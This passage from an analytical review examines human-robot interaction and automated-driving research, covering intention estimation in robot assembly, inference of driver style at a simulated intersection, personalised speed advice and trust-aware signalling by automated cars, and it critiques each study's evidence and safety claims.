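| HIT without verification | 171 | 0 | 13.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| HIT with verification | 167 | 0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

HIT again reduced effort and left no failures. The effort was small, since 32 joules is about enough to lift a one-kilogram bag 3.2 metres, but a factory worker would repeat the job many times a day. The participants also noticed the difference, and rated the full system almost as low for physical fatigue as the robot they never had to touch.

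The full system was also the second slowest of the four, at 167 seconds. The coexistence robot took 103 seconds, but the comparison somewhat favors it because it had only one attempt at each part and left almost half of them unassembled. The full system needed 1.74 recoveries per trial, and if these account for the whole 64-second difference, each one took about 37 seconds. People using hand guidance finished all four parts in 64 seconds. HIT therefore saves effort but takes considerably more time, at least at the speeds the researchers allowed.

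#### Mistaken approaches

The robot often approached people who did not want to guide it or who had changed their minds before touching it. This happened 0.58 times per trial without verification and 0.86 times with it, for a total of about 83 times in 116 HIT trials. Verification can cut these approaches short, but it could not have prevented them because it acts only after an approach has begun.

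In trials with at least one such case, people used 9.25 joules with verification and 20.49 without it. With verification, they no longer had to push away an arm that had come to them by mistake. Huang and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. They label the spreads around their averages as standard errors, but these are probably standard deviations, because a standard error of 45 seconds is implausibly large for the completion time of 59 trials. If they are standard deviations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas standard errors of that size would make it compatible with chance.

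Participants also gave the robot a higher rating for understanding whether they wanted to cooperate when it used verification (4.7) than when it did not (3.7), a statistically significant difference.

#### What the comparisons leave open

Participants rated the full system lower on perceived safety (3.7) than coexistence mode (4.1) or hand guidance (4.3). The difference from coexistence mode was not statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real difference. The version without verification scored 3.4, significantly below hand guidance. One participant felt unsafe because the robot was trying both to avoid people and to cooperate with them. Another felt relatively safe with hand guidance because the robot never moved on its own.

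The study does not show how much the hierarchy contributes. Cooperation has only one goal below it, so a single-level filter over all six goals could give similar estimates, with the probability of coexistence calculated by adding the probabilities of the other five goals. Neither study included such a filter. The order of the tests may also have affected the ratings, since the researchers balanced the order of the two HIT versions but do not report doing so for the simpler modes.

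There is also little evidence about how often the estimates were right. In the pilot paper, Huang and colleagues report that the system identified the task correctly in 90.4% of video frames and the mode in 94.5%. In the 2025 paper, the figures are 90.0% for task, 87.8% for mode, and 95.5% for verification. Each paper's figures come from a single trial that the researchers chose to display. The frequency of mistaken approaches is a better guide to how the system performs.

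### Where the safety comes from

Much of the protection in these experiments does not depend on knowing what the person wants. The arm ran at 30% of its maximum speed, steered away from the person's wrist and used force control to detect when a press was complete. The robot in the coexistence baseline had the same protections, and participants gave it a higher safety rating than either version of HIT. However, the system tracks only the right wrist, so the arm does not steer away from the left hand or the head.

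Intention estimates help the robot wait until the person has probably finished at a square before going there, but they also let it switch off avoidance and move towards someone. Misjudging the person's goal may only waste time, but the arm moves in the opposite direction if the robot gets the mode wrong.

The group acknowledged this risk in *Towards Safe Multi-Level Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2023), which describes two simpler safety systems alongside HIT. One pauses the robot when a camera detects a person within its range of movement. The other pauses it when sensors in its joints detect unexpected contact, and keeps it still until the readings have been calm for more than five seconds. Huang and colleagues considered both ready for industry, but described HIT as still under development and warned that wrong estimates could "result in dangerous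 actions".

Neither HIT study reports unintended contacts, near misses or the smallest distance between the arm and the person. According to the 2025 abstract, the system balances efficiency and comfort "while ensuring safety", but the only direct measure of safety is the participants' ratings, which were better for the simpler modes. The results are much better evidence that HIT saves effort and allows repairs than that it is safe.

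### Beyond a fixed list of intentions

HIT can only choose among the intentions its designers listed. Its probabilities always add up to one, so if someone reaches for a dropped tool, the filter must count the movement as evidence for one of the six goals. A new product would also need a new list. The 2025 paper names this as a limitation and suggests using language models to define intentions as the work goes on.

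The group had already tried something similar in a kitchen. In *LIT* (Huang, Pohovey and colleagues, 2024), a person names a dish, and a language model uses that request and the objects on the table to list the steps and identify which can be done in either order, such as slicing tomatoes and slicing cucumbers. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then describes what the person is doing. LIT keeps the same Bayesian filter, but gets the likelihoods by comparing this description with what the model would predict for each step. For the transition probabilities, it prompts the model for many possible next steps and counts the answers. The robot can then hand the person whatever the next step needs.

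Huang and colleagues tested the tracking on one recorded salad demonstration. They compared three ways of measuring how similar two descriptions are, but used a fixed set of transition probabilities throughout, so they did not test the transition probabilities from the language model. They also did not run a user study.

LIT removes the need for an engineer to write the list, but the list stays fixed once the task begins. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to add and remove possible goals after each action. Their robot also asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. This works in their cooking task, where the person and robot take turns, but an assembly robot may have less than a second to decide whether a hand is reaching for it.

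In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) later used LIT as a baseline on video of a person's morning routine at a desk. Each system had to recognise when to do six jobs, such as bringing milk or clearing away a bowl. LIT hardly ever offered help, and it did not improve over five days because it had no memory of the person's habits. Lee and colleagues' own system, which revised a written record of the routine after each day, cut its typical delay in offering help from about five seconds to one, but it also offered help more often when none was needed.

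## Inferring a driver's style at an intersection without labels

The driver-trait method of Liu and colleagues treats a driver's style as fixed, whereas HIT allows for a worker who changes goals every few seconds. Because the style is fixed, an automated car (the ego vehicle) can judge from how a driver approaches the intersection whether they will yield.

The setting is a simulated T-intersection without lights or signs. Traffic keeps to the left, and the ego vehicle has to turn right out of the side road, crossing the near lane and merging into the far one. If the ego vehicle moves in front of a conservative driver, the driver yields, but an aggressive driver ignores it and causes a collision. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path and chooses only its target speed, which can be 0, 0.5 or 3 metres per second.

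During training, the car gets a reward of 2.5 for completing the turn and −2 for a collision, along with smaller rewards for speed and a small penalty for delay. Suppose there is only one lane, 40% of drivers are conservative and yield, and the smaller terms don't count. Cutting in front of a random driver then gives an average reward of 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so the car does better to stay put. The average is positive only if more than about 44% of drivers yield. A car that can tell the drivers apart gets the full 2.5 by waiting for one who yields, typically the second or third to arrive.

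The penalty for a collision is smaller than the reward for a completed turn, so at the 44% threshold the car will turn despite a 56% chance of a crash. For the car to wait until it had a 99.9% chance of success, the penalty would have to be about 2,500. A mild penalty can make training easier, since a program that is penalized heavily in its early attempts may learn never to move. But it also means that the finished policy will risk some collisions to complete more turns.

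### Compressing a path into two numbers

The first stage uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and rebuild it. Liu and colleagues ran the simulation without the ego vehicle and recorded the other cars. At each time step, they kept the distance each car had travelled and its gap to the car ahead. They also rotated all the paths to face the same way so the network could not separate cars by lane.

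The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the whole path and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of two numbers. It then draws the code z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. A second recurrent network, the decoder, rebuilds the path one step at a time from the code and its own previous output. Training minimises

L = β D(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)) + ‖x − x̂‖

where x is the true path and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard bell curve, and discourages codes from scattering widely. Liu and colleagues set its weight β to only 5 × 10⁻⁸. If one of the two numbers had a mean of 3 and a spread of 1, this would add about 0.0000002 to the loss. Almost all the learning therefore comes from the second term, the error in the rebuilt path.

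The decoder isn't given the original path, so all the information specific to one car has to fit into two numbers. Those numbers are best used to record the driver's usual speed and following distance, which affect every step of the path, whereas recording a brief acceleration would help rebuild only a few steps.

This works because lasting habits are the main difference between the simulated drivers. Conservative drivers aim for 2.4 metres per second and leave gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres, while aggressive drivers aim for 3 metres per second and leave gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 metres. The loss has no term for style, so if something else varied more, the code would reflect that instead. Even here, the code also reflected whether the car in front had left the scene.

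### How well the code separates drivers

The dataset contained about 696,000 simulated paths, two thirds of which were used for training. To check what the encoder had learned, Liu and colleagues used the true labels to fit a linear classifier, which divides the two-dimensional codes with a straight line. It identified the driver's type in 98.08% of the test paths. The types overlapped mostly for very short paths and for drivers whose gaps were close to the boundary.

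Liu and colleagues compared their method with Morton and Kochenderfer's (2017) method from *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*. That method also compresses a path into a code, but it trains the encoder together with a network that predicts the driver's next action from the current situation and the code. A classifier on its codes reached only 60.22% accuracy, not much better than guessing between two equally common types. Liu and colleagues attribute this to predicting one action at a time, which they say rewards the encoder for recording short-term information, such as acceleration.

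Morton and Kochenderfer had much better results on their own simulated data, where the codes for four types of driver were largely distinct. Those drivers were easier to tell apart, with desired speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second and minimum gaps of 1 or 5 metres. Liu and colleagues' version of the method missed a subtler difference at the intersection, so its low score there doesn't show that the method can't learn driving style.

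The 98% figure also depends on how the drivers were scripted. The intersection task comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2020). In that version, all drivers had the same desired speed, and the two types' gaps overlapped. When they noticed the ego vehicle, conservative drivers closed their gap to between 0.5 and 0.8 of its original size, and aggressive drivers to 0.4 to 0.7. If each driver settled on one gap, a perfect observer who knew only that gap would identify the type about two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues removed the overlap and added a difference in speed, which made the styles much easier to recognise.

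### Driving on inferred traits

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a policy with reinforcement learning. The encoder regularly processes each car's recent path and updates the two numbers that represent its driver's traits. The policy receives these numbers, the other cars' positions, and the ego vehicle's position and velocity. It uses attention to weight the other cars, then a recurrent network to choose a target speed. Once the ego vehicle has passed a lane, the system stops updating the numbers for drivers in that lane.

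They ran the experiment with three mixes of conservative and aggressive drivers and tested each policy on 500 new cases per mix. Their policy's success rate averaged 2 percentage points below that of a policy given the true labels, so better estimates of style could add very little in this simulation. Removing attention lowered the success rate by 3 to 14 points.

The policy also did better than one trained without any trait information. The second policy also had a recurrent network, so it could learn to recognise styles for itself, but it had to do so while learning to drive. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs, though reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same program. A two-point gap in 500 cases could also easily be due to chance.

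#### Cascading error

Ma and colleagues approached the same problem differently, training a classifier on labelled drivers and giving their policy the true labels during training. In use, the policy relied on the classifier's guesses. They trained with true labels because successful turns are rare early in training, and correct labels help the policy find them. Keeping the classifier and policy as separate networks also worked better than letting them share an encoder.

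When Liu and colleagues reproduced this approach, their classifier was 96% accurate and the policy did well with true labels, but the success rate fell significantly when they combined the two. This is a cascading error, in which a small mistake at one stage causes a larger failure at the next. Because the policy was trained only on correct labels, it did not learn to act cautiously in case a label was wrong.

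A 4% error rate can make a much larger share of the "conservative" labels wrong. Suppose 20% of drivers are conservative and the ego vehicle pulls out in front of the first one the classifier labels as conservative. Out of 1,000 drivers, the classifier gives that label to 192 of the 200 conservative ones and 32 of the 800 aggressive ones, so one in seven drivers labeled conservative won't yield. If the car has to rely on two such labels, one in each lane, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 27%, or about 11% if 40% of drivers are conservative.

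Training the policy on the encoder's output largely avoids this problem, because the policy receives the same imperfect estimates in training as in use. But this doesn't require learning without labels, since Liu and colleagues could also have trained a policy on the 96% classifier's output. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of their advantage comes from the unsupervised code. They also used the same policy architecture for every method, so they tested Ma and colleagues' training procedure but not Ma and colleagues' full system.

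Ma and colleagues' own system completed only about 30% of its turns, still well above their baselines. In most of the failures, the car waited until time ran out because the traffic was often too dense for a safe turn. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### From scripted drivers to real ones

Liu and colleagues' simulation has only two types of driver, whose styles never change. The cars never turn or change lanes, and the ego vehicle always detects and tracks all of them. The researchers suggest future work with real driving data, more complex internal states and limited sensor range.

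The most important simplification is that a simulated driver's style always predicts whether they will yield, because the researchers wrote both behaviours into the same two driver types. The encoder learns about speed and following distance, and the policy learns that these predict who will yield. A real driver who follows closely may still let someone out, and an aggressive driver will usually brake to avoid a crash. The experiment shows that the method can find and use a link between style and yielding when one exists, but not how strong that link is on real roads.

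Real data also makes the first stage harder. In *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching*, Zink, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) used recordings from Volkswagen's fleet to study how people approach a slower car ahead. They first tried a standard autoencoder and a variational one. Neither gave useful driver profiles, because the codes mainly described the manoeuvre, and paths from the same driver were not encoded close together.

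They solved this by grouping the training paths by driver. Their encoder combines 20 approaches by one person into a profile, and training pulls the code for each approach towards that profile. The decoder also receives the starting conditions separately, so the code doesn't need to include them. A classifier could then identify which of six drivers was driving from one approach, with 93% accuracy. Always guessing the most frequent driver would have been right about 31% of the time.

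This is evidence that people have recognisable driving habits, at least when approaching another car at speed. But the encoder had trained on those same six drivers, and it required the driver's identity. Zink and colleagues also used the profiles to help predict how a driver would handle fast approaches from how they handled slow ones. When they left a driver out of the training data for this prediction, the profile reduced the error for one driver (from 0.71 to 0.60, where 1 is the error of a simpler method) but increased it for another (from 0.16 to 0.23). An automated car at a junction would be in a similar position, since it usually won't have encountered the other drivers.

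### Giving drivers personalised advice

The group next used trait inference to advise a human driver. In *PeRP* (2023), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated 40 cars on a circular road, where small changes in speed build up into stop-and-go waves. One policy gave a driver a recommended speed intended to smooth the traffic. A variational autoencoder inferred whether that driver tended to go faster or slower than advised, and a second policy adjusted the advice to compensate. A driver who usually goes 2.5 metres per second slower than advised might get a higher recommendation.

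The average speed was up to 22% higher than with a constant recommended speed, and 4% higher than with the uncorrected advice when each recommendation lasted five seconds. Most of this gain did not come from knowing the driver's trait, since the average speed was only 0.2% to 2.7% higher than with a correcting policy that had no trait information. The policy with inferred traits did slightly better than one with the true traits, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to differences in exploration during training. If they are right, such differences could also explain the small gain from trait inference.

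In a follow-up, *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024), Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea with 16 participants in a driving simulator. They added reaction time as a second trait and compared three kinds of advice, which changed every 5, 7 or 10 seconds. The table shows the participants' average speed in metres per second.

| Time between changes | Original advice | Corrected, no trait information | Corrected, with inferred traits |
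|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.33 | 7.31 | 6.52 |
| 7 s | 5.55 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
| 10 s | 5.01 | 6.75 | 7.05 |

Correcting the advice clearly helped, but adding the traits helped only when the advice changed every 10 seconds. The simulated tests showed the same pattern, and Hasan and colleagues concluded that the traits added little to what the policy could already learn from the traffic at each step. Unlike the simulated drivers, the participants braked abruptly, and their speeds were irregular even before the advice began. An encoder trained on scripted drivers may therefore have inferred their traits incorrectly, although the study did not test this directly.

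### Influencing drivers instead of reading them

An automated car can also try to change what another driver does. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, studied a car that nudges forward at an intersection to make a human driver more cautious. The driver doesn't know whether the car will go or stop. The car commits to a public rule under which it always nudges before going and sometimes nudges before stopping. If it always nudged, drivers would soon learn to ignore the nudges.

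The hidden quantity is now the driver's trust in the signal, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. After seeing a nudge, the driver believes that the car will go with probability

(1 − θ) × prior + θ × Bayesian estimate

where the prior is the driver's belief before the nudge, and the Bayesian estimate is what a fully trusting driver would conclude from it. In the simulation, the prior is 0.2 and trust is 0.6, and drivers become cautious once their belief reaches 0.4. The car can achieve this while also nudging about 22% of the times it intends to stop. Because it intends to stop much more often than to go, almost half of its nudges are bluffs. Peng and colleagues consider this transparent because the rule is public, but real drivers would have to know the rule. If trust is below 0.25, no nudge can persuade the driver.

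In an hour of simulated traffic, the method had no collisions and made drivers cautious in 38% of encounters. A version that wrongly assumed full trust used nudges that were too short, and 20.3% of encounters ended in a collision. A car that never nudged also avoided collisions, but it always had to give way.

The collision rate follows almost directly from the assumptions. The car intends to go in 20% of encounters, and if the nudge fails, it drives on as though the nudge had worked. This is another cascading error, because a wrong estimate of trust leads directly to a crash. The successful version also has no margin for such an error, because it bluffs as often as it can while keeping the driver's belief at exactly 0.4. If trust were 0.59 instead of 0.6, the belief would be just under 0.397, and under the model's rules every driver would ignore the nudge. Peng and colleagues assumed that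 the car knows each driver's trust exactly and that this trust never changes. They plan to have the car learn trust over repeated encounters and to test the method with people.
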